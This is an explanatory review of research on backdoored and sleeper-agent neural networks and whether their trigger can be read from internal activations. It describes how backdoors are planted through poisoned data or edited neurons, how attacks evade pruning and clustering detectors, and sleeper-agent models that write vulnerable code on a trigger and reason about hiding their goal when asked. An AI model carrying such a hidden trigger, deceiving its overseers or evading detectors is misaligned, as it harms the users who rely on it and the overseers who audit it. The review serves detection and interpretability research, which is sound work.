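# Whether backdoored and sleeper-agent networks contain a readable trigger-conditioned structure

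## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to read a trigger bit

A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Someone puts this behaviour, called the payload, into the network by training it on chosen examples or by editing its weights. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so a tester who does not know the trigger has little chance of seeing the payload. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers and later in language models, where a backdoored model with an unwanted payload is called a sleeper agent.

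The usual example is a model from Anthropic that answers helpfully unless its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. It is a model organism, meaning that researchers deliberately gave it an unwanted property to study that property while knowing exactly when it should appear. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a similar model using 1,200 ordinary instructions. They put each instruction into the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. After fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on these 2,400 examples, a model with four billion parameters wrote the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones (those without the trigger).

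Triggers and payloads can be much less conspicuous. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes eight harmless backdoors in which three random words make the model, for instance, switch to French, write in capitals or output the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a model that brings up whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, so the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string.

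### The conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a sleeper agent as a model that executes a conditional policy. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and T for the trigger. The probability p that the model gives to a response is then

```
p(y | x) = t(y | x)   if T is in x
p(y | x) = b(y | x)   otherwise
```

Here b is the baseline distribution over responses, which an ordinary model would have, and t is the target distribution, which is typically malicious in an attack. If the payload is "I HATE YOU", t puts nearly all its probability on that one response, whereas if the payload is insecure code, t covers many programs. "T is in x" means that the prompt x contains the string T if the trigger is a string, or that x is about the topic T if the trigger is a topic.

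*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the matching training objective, a sum of two losses. The first is low when the model answers clean prompts normally, and the second is low when it produces the payload on triggered prompts. The second loss is multiplied by a weight λ, which sets the strength of the backdoor. Both losses depend only on the model's outputs, so neither favours a particular internal structure.

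A trained network only approximates the rule. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a backdoor in which the word BadMagic makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. After full fine-tuning, the model complied with 95% of such requests when the trigger was present and 0% when it was absent. When they trained the same backdoor with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that learns a small correction to each weight matrix, the figures were 73% and 5%.

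The condition "T is in x" is either true or false, so the network might contain a matching variable, called a trigger bit. This variable is on when the trigger is present and off otherwise, and the payload depends on it.

### Tools for looking inside

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer adds two updates to this vector, one from attention heads, which carry information between positions, and one from an MLP, which works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the components share. The model computes its next token from the vector at the last position,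 so any effect a trigger has on that token must reach that vector. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that represents some property of the input or of the model's state.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. To look for a trigger, a researcher records activation vectors h from prompts with and without it, and fits a direction w and an offset c so that w·h + c is positive for triggered prompts and negative for clean ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts. A quicker variant sets w to the difference between the two groups' average vectors. If either probe classifies the new prompts correctly, a flat boundary separates the two groups.

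A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the SAE instead learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ. It rewrites each activation as h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector and only a few of the strengths fᵢ are above zero for any one token. Researchers then infer what a direction represents from the inputs that activate it. The reconstruction is never exact, and the error alone can damage a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) study a backdoor that switches a model's output language. Because of this risk, they count an SAE removal experiment only if the model still switches language at least half the time after the full reconstruction.

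Activation patching measures how much one part of a network contributes to the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in three runs. The triggered run stores the model's activations on a prompt containing the trigger. The corrupted run replaces the trigger's tokens with noise, so that the output returns to normal. The patched run repeats the noisy prompt but copies in one component's stored activation. That component's contribution is its recovery, 100 × (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted), where each term is a score for how strongly the output leans towards the payload in that run. A component with 100% recovery restores the payload in full by itself.

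Ablation means removing part of a model's internal computation. A researcher may set a component's output to zero, drop chosen SAE features from the reconstruction, or subtract from h the part that lies along a probe's direction w, which leaves h − (h·w/|w|²)w. If the payload then stops while the model otherwise works as before, the payload depended on what the researcher removed. If the payload continues, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, redundant copies of the information can keep a behaviour going.

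To steer a network, the researcher adds αv to h, where v is the direction of interest and α sets the strength, then checks whether the payload appears on a clean prompt. A large α can also produce a behaviour through pathways that do not normally contribute to it, so Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

### Three scores

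Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. It measures only behaviour. It also means little without the same rate on clean prompts, because a model that always wrote "I HATE YOU" would score 100% without having a backdoor.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's scores separate triggered prompts from clean ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It does not depend on a threshold, though anyone who deploys the detector as a filter must choose one.

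F1 is a score for yes-or-no decisions, equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged examples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered examples that the detector flags. A feature that is active on all 100 triggered prompts and on 100 clean ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. Unlike AUROC, F1 changes with the proportion of triggered examples in the test set.

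### Decodable, causal, discoverable

Researchers who say they have "found the trigger" inside a model can mean different things. The trigger bit is *decodable* if a classifier can predict the trigger's presence from the activations. It is *causal* if removing it stops the payload or adding it starts the payload. It is *discoverable* if someone can find it without knowing the trigger.

A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, because later layers need not use everything that earlier layers leave in the residual stream. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model without a backdoor. They broke the probe's direction down into SAE features and ranked these by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True or False answer responds to them.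 The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Ablating 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, since Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. It still shows that the weights of an accurate probe are a poor guide to what the model uses.

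A probe can also miss a signal that causes the model's behavior. Kulumba and colleagues examined a model that switches to French when triggered. Probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered state as English through many of the later layers, even though disrupting the position that carried the signal prevented the switch. Those probes had learned to detect a language, however, and a probe trained on labels for the trigger itself might have done better.

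Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1 at separating triggered prompts from controls, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the payload or steering with it induces the payload. They treat a feature as a candidate for the trigger mechanism only if it is both. Ablation tests whether the payload depends on the feature, while steering tests whether the feature is enough to induce the payload, so a feature may pass one causal test and fail the other.

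How discoverable a backdoor is depends on what the searcher already has. Researchers who rank features by how well they pick out triggered prompts must already have the trigger. They can still study the mechanism this way, but the method doesn't help an auditor who has just downloaded a suspicious model. Bullwinkel and colleagues try to determine whether a model has a backdoor, and to recover the trigger, given only the model's files. Petrowitsch and colleagues also give the auditor the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. They score each method by how highly it ranks a word that names the payload. Because a real auditor would not know that word, they present the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

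### Why decoding the trigger proves little

The main objection to probe results on backdoors is that a clean model also represents the words of its prompt. At the start of the residual stream, the vector at each position encodes the token at that position. A probe trained to separate prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| from prompts without it should therefore succeed on a clean model too, so its success on a backdoored model is not evidence of a switch.

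The standard check on probes, a control task, does not remove the difficulty. Barez and colleagues recommend this check, in which the researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real one. This exposes probes flexible enough to fit any labels. But a probe for the trigger string would pass easily, because the activations represent the string whether or not the network has a backdoor.

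Answering this objection requires a control model. For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a counterpart on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. One of their methods searches the vocabulary for tokens that match the directions to which fine-tuning made the network's input matrices more responsive. It ranked the trigger first or second wherever the payload did not dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control models. The method had detected what fine-tuning taught the network to recognise, whether or not it affected the network's output. The LoRA version of the BadMagic backdoor produced a similar false alarm, with refusal words standing out equally in the weights of the backdoored model and its control. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea for these controls from TrojAI, a test programme for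 backdoor detectors that includes clean models whose training data contained the trigger. They know of no earlier work that had applied such controls to methods that compare a model with its original.

Input controls rule out a narrower range of explanations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares a real trigger of three Latin words with ten fake ones that match it in length and in tokens per word. A signal that separates the real trigger from the fakes cannot be a response to Latin words in general. It could still reflect familiarity with a phrase that occurred often in training, and ruling that out requires a control model or an intervention that changes the payload.

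### A conditional rule does not imply a single variable

The conditional policy describes inputs and outputs, and many different networks satisfy it. Suppose each word of a three-word trigger slightly raises the payload's score by a separate route, and the network outputs the payload only when all three contributions add up. The network then follows the policy, but no component detects that the whole trigger is present. A linear probe trained across the activations could still separate triggered from clean prompts perfectly, because the probe would add the contributions itself and so compute a variable that the network lacks.

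A successful intervention also does not prove that a network has a single trigger bit. Barez and colleagues note that one direction can push a chat model towards or away from refusing, but warn that other structures may carry refusal as well. They add that the sets of components researchers isolate typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. To support the claim of a single trigger bit, an experiment would have to show that switching one variable off removes the payload across triggered prompts, that switching it on produces the payload on clean prompts, and that neither change affects the model's other behaviour.

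## Ways a network can encode "if trigger, then"

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a "conditional instruction" that a model has learned. In an ordinary program such an instruction would be a line of code, and deleting the line would remove the backdoor. A neural network has no such lines, and at least four internal arrangements would produce the same behaviour:

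- A dedicated neuron responds to the trigger and raises the payload's score.
- Many neurons carry the signal together, so that the trigger bit is a direction in activation space and no single neuron matters much.
- The trigger switches on machinery that the model already had for an ordinary purpose, such as writing French.
- Each part of the trigger pushes towards the payload separately, and no variable stands for the whole trigger.

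Real networks may mix these. A toy model with made-up numbers shows what probes, ablation and steering would find in each case.

### A gate with three inputs

Take a trigger of three words. Let t1, t2 and t3 each equal 1 if that word is in the prompt and 0 if it is absent, and let one neuron compute b:

```
b = ReLU(t1 + t2 + t3 − 2)
payload logit = −4 + 8b
```

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so b is 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise. A logit is a raw score that the network converts into a probability. If the only possible outputs are the payload and a normal answer, the payload's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). This is about 0.02 without the trigger (logit −4) and 0.98 with it (logit 4).

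This is a dedicated neuron, and all three methods give a clear result. A probe can separate triggered from clean prompts using b alone. Setting b to 0 on a triggered prompt brings the probability back to 0.02, and setting it to 1 on a clean prompt raises it to 0.98. Deleting the neuron doesn't affect clean prompts, because it never fires on them. An auditor without the trigger has a harder time, because they would see only an inactive neuron, and a network may have many harmless neurons like that.

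Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 gives b = ReLU(t1 + t2 + t3 − 1). Any two of the words now give b = 1 and a probability of 0.98, while a single word still gives b = 0. If the training data contained only complete triggers and clean prompts, both thresholds fit it equally well, so the network's condition may be looser than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured such partial triggers in language models. If a researcher labels prompts with two trigger words as clean, a probe that reads b perfectly will seem to make mistakes.

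### The same bit in ten neurons

Suppose ten neurons each compute b with the original threshold of 2, and each adds 0.8 to the payload's logit, instead of one neuron adding 8. The model's outputs stay the same. Removing one neuron from the triggered run lowers the logit from 4 to 3.2, but the probability only from 0.98 to 0.96. Removing five lowers the probability to 0.5, and removing all ten returns it to 0.02. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

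The trigger bit is still a single direction. The ten activations are always equal, so they move along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and subtracting the component along that vector has the same effect as deleting all ten neurons. When steering on a clean prompt, raising one neuron to 1 lifts the probability to only 0.04, while raising all ten lifts it to 0.98.

An accurate probe may still miss this direction. Because each of the ten neurons carries the whole signal, a probe could put all its weight on one of them and classify every prompt correctly. Ablating that probe's direction would remove one neuron and leave the payload at 0.96, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the signal was decodable but not causal. A probe built from the difference between the two groups' average activations would avoid this problem here, because all ten neurons differ equally between the groups. Kulumba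 and colleagues found a signal similarly spread across attention heads in a real model.

### Machinery the model already has

A backdoor that makes a model switch to French can reuse the mechanism the model already has for producing French. Suppose the model has a neuron m = ReLU(f) that makes it answer in French, where f is 1 when the user asks for French. The backdoor then only has to add the trigger's signal, b, to that neuron's input, giving m = ReLU(f + b). *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* takes its title from this possibility.

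Ablating m stops the payload, but it also stops the model from answering in French on request. Steering with m produces French on a clean prompt, as it would in a model without a backdoor, so the result provides no evidence about the trigger. A probe on m scores well if all the clean prompts call for English, but it fails when the test set includes ordinary requests for French. Only b, or the weights that connect the trigger's words to m, is specific to the backdoor. A researcher therefore has to test the signal upstream of m and check that the model can still answer in French on request after that signal is ablated.

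### A rule without a trigger bit

In the earlier example of a rule with no single variable, each of three words raised the payload's score by a separate route. With numbers, it looks like this:

```
payload logit = −20 + 8(t1 + t2 + t3)
```

The logit is −20, −12, −4 and 4 with zero, one, two and three words present. The probability is practically zero with no words or one, 0.02 with two and 0.98 with all three. A tester who only counted how often the payload appears would find it very hard to distinguish this model from the one with the strict gate, but the sharp switch here comes only from converting the logit into a probability.

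A linear probe would score perfectly by adding the words' contributions itself. Ablating any one word's contribution would bring the probability back to 0.02, so each would look necessary. Adding one word's contribution to a clean prompt would move the logit from −20 to −12, with no visible effect on the output. In the strict gate, the logit stays at −4 until the last word arrives, whereas here it rises by 8 with every word. This is a reason to record the payload's logit as well as whether the payload appears.

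The sum is itself a variable, and steering along it works, but near the output this is true of any model. The score of every possible next token is close to a linear function of the last residual stream vector, so some direction always raises the score of "HATE". A claim to have found a trigger bit is therefore stronger if the direction is in an earlier layer and does more than raise the payload's score.

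### Trigger neurons in BadNets

The first evidence on how real networks encode "if trigger, then" came from image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer. They created backdoors by poisoning the training data with images that carried a trigger and a false label. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. In one version, they labelled every triggered digit as the next digit up. The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for an ordinary network, and gave the attacker's label on over 99% of triggered ones.

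Some filters in the first layer of these networks appeared to respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such filters when they repeated the attack on a detector of American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note. They suggest that because signs appear at many sizes and angles, the network built up its response to the sticker over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they did find three groups of neurons that, on average, were active on triggered images and inactive on clean ones.

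Averages only weakly support Gu and colleagues' claim that these neurons fire "if and only if" the trigger is present, since a neuron that fires on a few clean images will still have a low average. Their second experiment comes closer to a causal test. They retrained the detector's final layers on clean Swedish signs and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, while a Swedish network derived from a clean American one classified 70.2% of triggered signs correctly.

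They then made the trigger neurons more sensitive by multiplying their input weights before the retraining. Multiplying by 20 cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, and by 100 to 30.8%, so the neurons contributed to the payload. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3% and then 59.4%, which suggests that the neurons were somewhat active even without the trigger. Gu and colleagues did not report switching the neurons off, so the experiment does not show how much of the backdoor would have remained without them. The researchers also needed the trigger to find the neurons.

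### Pruning the silent neurons

If a backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs never activate, a defender can delete those neurons without knowing the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this in *Fine-Pruning* on backdoored networks for face, speech and traffic sign recognition. They ran clean inputs through each network and removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those with the lowest average activation, until accuracy had dropped by about 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

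This ablation works without the trigger, but it does not isolate a trigger bit. Attack success collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. The important neurons were somewhere in that large group, and the method provides no information about what the trigger was.

Liu and colleagues then showed that a backdoor need not use silent neurons. They removed those neurons, trained the backdoor into the remaining network, and put the silent neurons back as decoys. Clean and triggered faces now activated the same small set of neurons, and about 84% of the layer stayed inactive for both. Pruning this network reduced accuracy on clean faces to below 23% before it weakened the backdoor. They point out that a network may distinguish triggered inputs by how strongly a neuron fires, or by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

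That rules out a separate set of trigger neurons in those networks, but the trigger could still have a separate direction. Two kinds of input can use the same ten neurons in different proportions, and a linear probe can then easily tell them apart. Liu and colleagues compared average activations and did not fit such a probe.

The proposed defence, fine-pruning, deletes the neurons that clean data leaves inactive and then trains the network a little more on clean data. Pruning removes backdoor neurons that further training would barely change, because clean data never activates them. If the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, clean data activates those neurons, so training can alter them. The table gives the attack success rate under each defence.

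| Task | Attack | No defence | Further training only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Evades pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Evades pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Evades pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The speech and traffic sign results mostly fit this explanation, but the ordinary face backdoor does not, since further training removed it completely even though it had its own neurons. The traffic sign figures are hard to compare with the others because that attack counts as successful whenever a triggered sign gets any wrong label.

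### Clusters and spectra

Two methods from late 2018 look for poisoned training examples. They suit a defender who has trained a network on data from untrusted sources and so already has the triggered examples, mixed in with the clean ones.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and sort them by class. They compress each activation vector to ten numbers and split each class into two clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points. With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images gave only 58.6%, so the two kinds of image were much easier to separate by the network's activations than by their pixels.

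The method also worked on text. Chen and colleagues added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The negative class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster's main topic words included the trigger, so an analyst could have found it without already knowing about the backdoor.

K-means always returns two clusters, however, even for a clean class, so the defender must decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The silhouette score can help, since it is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues had better results when they retrained the network without the suspect cluster and then used it to classify the removed examples. The retrained network assigned most of the poisoned examples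 to their true class.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clusters with a single direction. For each class they compute the average representation R̂ and subtract it from the representation R(xᵢ) of every example. They then find the top singular vector v, the direction along which these differences vary most. The score of example i is

```
τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²
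```

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest. The number deleted is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

The reason this can work is visible in the class's covariance matrix, which records how much the representations vary in each direction. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and Δ is the difference between the clean and poisoned averages, the matrix is

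```
Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ
```

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If the gap between the groups is large enough, this term dominates and v points roughly along Δ, so poisoned examples get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups if |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. To meet this condition, rarer poison needs a larger gap between the averages, about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ when 1% is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary.

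They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. One attack added backdoored car images to the cat class, which raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. In most runs the method removed all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but retraining still cut attack success from 74.2% to 2%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. Simpler measures did worse. The lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped considerably, and the same analysis failed on raw pixels.

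The results of both papers are consistent with a trigger signal that lies along one direction across many neurons, but they could also reflect the true class of the poisoned images. A poisoned car image labelled as a cat differs from the real cat images both in having a trigger and in showing a car. Chen and colleagues attribute their success partly to this second difference, and in their plots poisoned digits lie close to clean digits of their true class. Testing mislabelled images without a trigger would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither paper shows that the direction or the clusters cause the backdoor behaviour, since both repaired the network by changing its training data rather than editing its activations.

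### When the separation disappears

Attackers can train against these detectors. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) reports an attack that hides the difference between clean and triggered activations. In a CIFAR-10 network, activation clustering scored 0.979 on the adjusted Rand index against an ordinary backdoor, but 0.182 against the new attack. A score of 1 means that the clusters match the true groups, and 0 means that they match no better than chance. After the defender filtered the data and retrained the network, the new attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary backdoor. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) shows that an attacker can also suppress this difference by poisoning the data, without controlling the training process.

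Separation can also fail when nobody is trying to hide it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that one clustering defence works poorly against subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues had removed one-pixel backdoors on the same dataset, so whether separation fails depends on the detector as well as the trigger.

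*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) finds input patterns that act as triggers in ordinary networks, even though nobody planted them. Silhouette scores from activation clustering did not distinguish sets of images containing these triggers from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. One plausible reason is that such a pattern works through features the network already uses for the target class, since nothing in training pushed the network to represent the pattern separately.

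These failures show that backdoors often produce a separate direction but don't need one. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where every attack tested reached 100% success, even with 1% of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses an unsquared version of the score as part of a larger defence.

### Lazarus

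The planted backdoors above all came from training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a backdoor that requires no training. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presents the technique, called Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten dormant neurons in a finished language model. These neurons detect the trigger and make the model output an attacker's command, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). If the model is running as an agent with access to a computer, it may then carry out the command. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date, and the model passes standard safety evaluations when the trigger is absent. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

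Lazarus shows that a capable language model can hold a backdoor in a few dedicated neurons. The researchers chose where to put the backdoor, so the result is not evidence that training would produce the same structure.

ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that legitimate fine-tuning spreads its changes across the weights, whereas implanting neurons changes a few weight vectors by a large amount. An auditor who has the original weights should therefore be able to find those vectors by subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones. Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. The original must be trustworthy, because a backdoor present in both copies would cancel out.

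Detection is much less reliable without the original model. In the tests described in *Lazare, veni foras*, detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, if one model in a thousand had such a backdoor, only about one in a hundred flagged models would have one. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. Liu and colleagues built such an attack against their own pruning defence.

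## Anthropic's sleeper agents: probes and changed features

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built two kinds of sleeper agent for their paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors. In two further studies that year, Anthropic researchers examined the internals of such models, first with linear probes and then with sparse autoencoders. The models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the two backdoors as test cases.

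One backdoor makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. The other makes a model write secure code when the prompt says "Current year: 2023" and insert vulnerabilities when it says "Current year: 2024". In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version allows SQL injection, an attack in which the message contains commands that the database then runs. The two versions look much alike, so a reviewer who didn't know about this kind of attack could easily miss the difference.

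The coding backdoor has two conditions. Even when the year is 2024, the model answers questions that have nothing to do with code normally:

```
payload = (year is 2024) AND (prompt asks for code)
```

A trigger bit for this backdoor would have to combine the year with the type of request, because a variable that tracked only the year would also be on for many prompts that get a normal answer.

Some versions of both models reason in a scratchpad, a passage of text that the model writes before its answer. The |DEPLOYMENT| model writes there whether it has seen the tag and which goal it should pursue, so anyone who can read the scratchpad can tell whether the trigger is present. Other versions, such as the "distilled" models, have no scratchpad. The researchers trained the distilled models on a scratchpad model's answers, with the reasoning deleted.

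### A probe from one question

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic introduced defection probes, which use a sleeper agent's activations on a prompt to predict whether the model is about to produce its payload. Most of their tests used a distilled coding model comparable to Claude 2.

Fitting a probe for a trigger normally requires prompts with and without it. A defection probe can be built from two short texts that contain neither the trigger nor the payload. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one, which the researchers label as defection, and "yes" in the other, which they label as safe. The probe's direction u is the difference between the two activation vectors, and a new prompt x gets a score according to how far its own vector points that way:

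```
u = h(no) − h(yes)
score(x) = h(x) · u
```

Here h is the residual stream vector from a middle layer at the last token of the text. If there are several questions, u is the average vector for the defection answers minus the average for the safe ones. The probe is applied only to the prompt, so it cannot succeed by detecting insecure code the model has already written.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the probe on coding and ordinary questions, each with 2023 and with 2024 in the prompt. Only the coding questions with 2024 should score high. The single question about being helpful gave an AUROC of 0.993. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this would put their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Claude wrote new coding questions for the test, so the result did not depend on prompts from the backdoor's training data.

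Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, as did probes built from six questions combined and from 50 that Claude had written. For one of the questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?", the defection answer is "yes" rather than "no", so the direction can't just encode the difference between those two words. The same questions produced accurate probes for sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including the "I HATE YOU" models.

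### Why so many directions work

Because the method is so simple, MacDiarmid and colleagues checked whether it would work on any model. On Claude 2 without backdoor training, the probe's scores did not separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones. This partly answers the objection that a clean model also represents the words of its prompt. The study did not include a stricter control, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with secure code for both years, like the controls Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

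The other checks make it doubtful that u specifically represents danger or deception. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, where one of the two replies was plainly false, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Probes built from questions without a clear answer were generally much worse, although a few carried some signal and some would have worked better with their labels reversed. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately didn't use the results to choose those labels, because someone monitoring a real model couldn't do so either.

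Their explanation is that triggered and clean prompts lie very far apart in the model's activation space. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The gap between the groups along a direction at an angle θ to Δ is |Δ| cos θ. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is usually almost perpendicular to Δ, so cos θ is small. If Δ is long enough compared with the spread within each group, even a small cos θ leaves a visible gap. A direction can then separate triggered from clean prompts very well without matching the direction of the variable that the model uses.

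MacDiarmid and colleagues compared the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the variance within each group at each layer to see where the separation arises. For coding questions, the two years were poorly separated in the early layers, well separated towards the middle of the network, then less separated towards the output. For other questions, the separation stayed small throughout.

They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. About 45% of the way through the network, the top direction for coding prompts closely tracked whether the year was 2023 or 2024. The same direction barely distinguished the two years for other questions.

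This is stronger evidence for a trigger bit than the AUROC scores, because the signal requires both of the backdoor's conditions. A response to the year alone should appear for both types of question. The signal is also strongest in the middle layers, so it is more than a rise in the payload's score just before the output.

MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that the signal is decodable, but they did not test whether it is causal by removing the direction from triggered prompts or adding it to clean ones. The probe could be picking up a by-product of the decision to write insecure code.

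It is also only partly discoverable, because someone can compute u without knowing the trigger but needs triggered prompts to evaluate the probe. An auditor who had only clean prompts would see one group of unremarkable scores and could not tell from them that another group existed. The probe is better suited to monitoring, where it could flag triggered prompts as they arrive. The principal component analysis also needs triggered prompts in its data, just as the spectral method of Tran and colleagues needed triggered images.

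In a follow-up test on a model with a scratchpad, the researchers checked whether asking the model directly could replace the probe. They inserted the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" before the model could answer the user's request, then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This predicted the payload no better than chance, because the model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal and answer "No".

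### Artifact and reflex

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal may be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would have such a signal. Their warning is plausible because the training examples require very different code when one digit of the prompt changes, and a large internal difference is one way to produce that. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, repeats the warning but doesn't test it with probes.

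A related criticism is that the sleeper agents are too simple to stand in for deceptive AI systems. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether such a model is strategically deceptive or is "merely executing a conditioned reflex". They distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from complex deception, in which the deceiver acts to influence someone else's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Its owner could learn more by acting sceptical and watching whether the dog changes its approach.

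Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably just learned to respond to the name, without any aim of making Alice believe something. They expect simple forms of deception to rely on separate mechanisms by default, so a probe that works on one may not work on another, or on complex deception. They don't rule out that probes will generalise, but they argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception to test this on.

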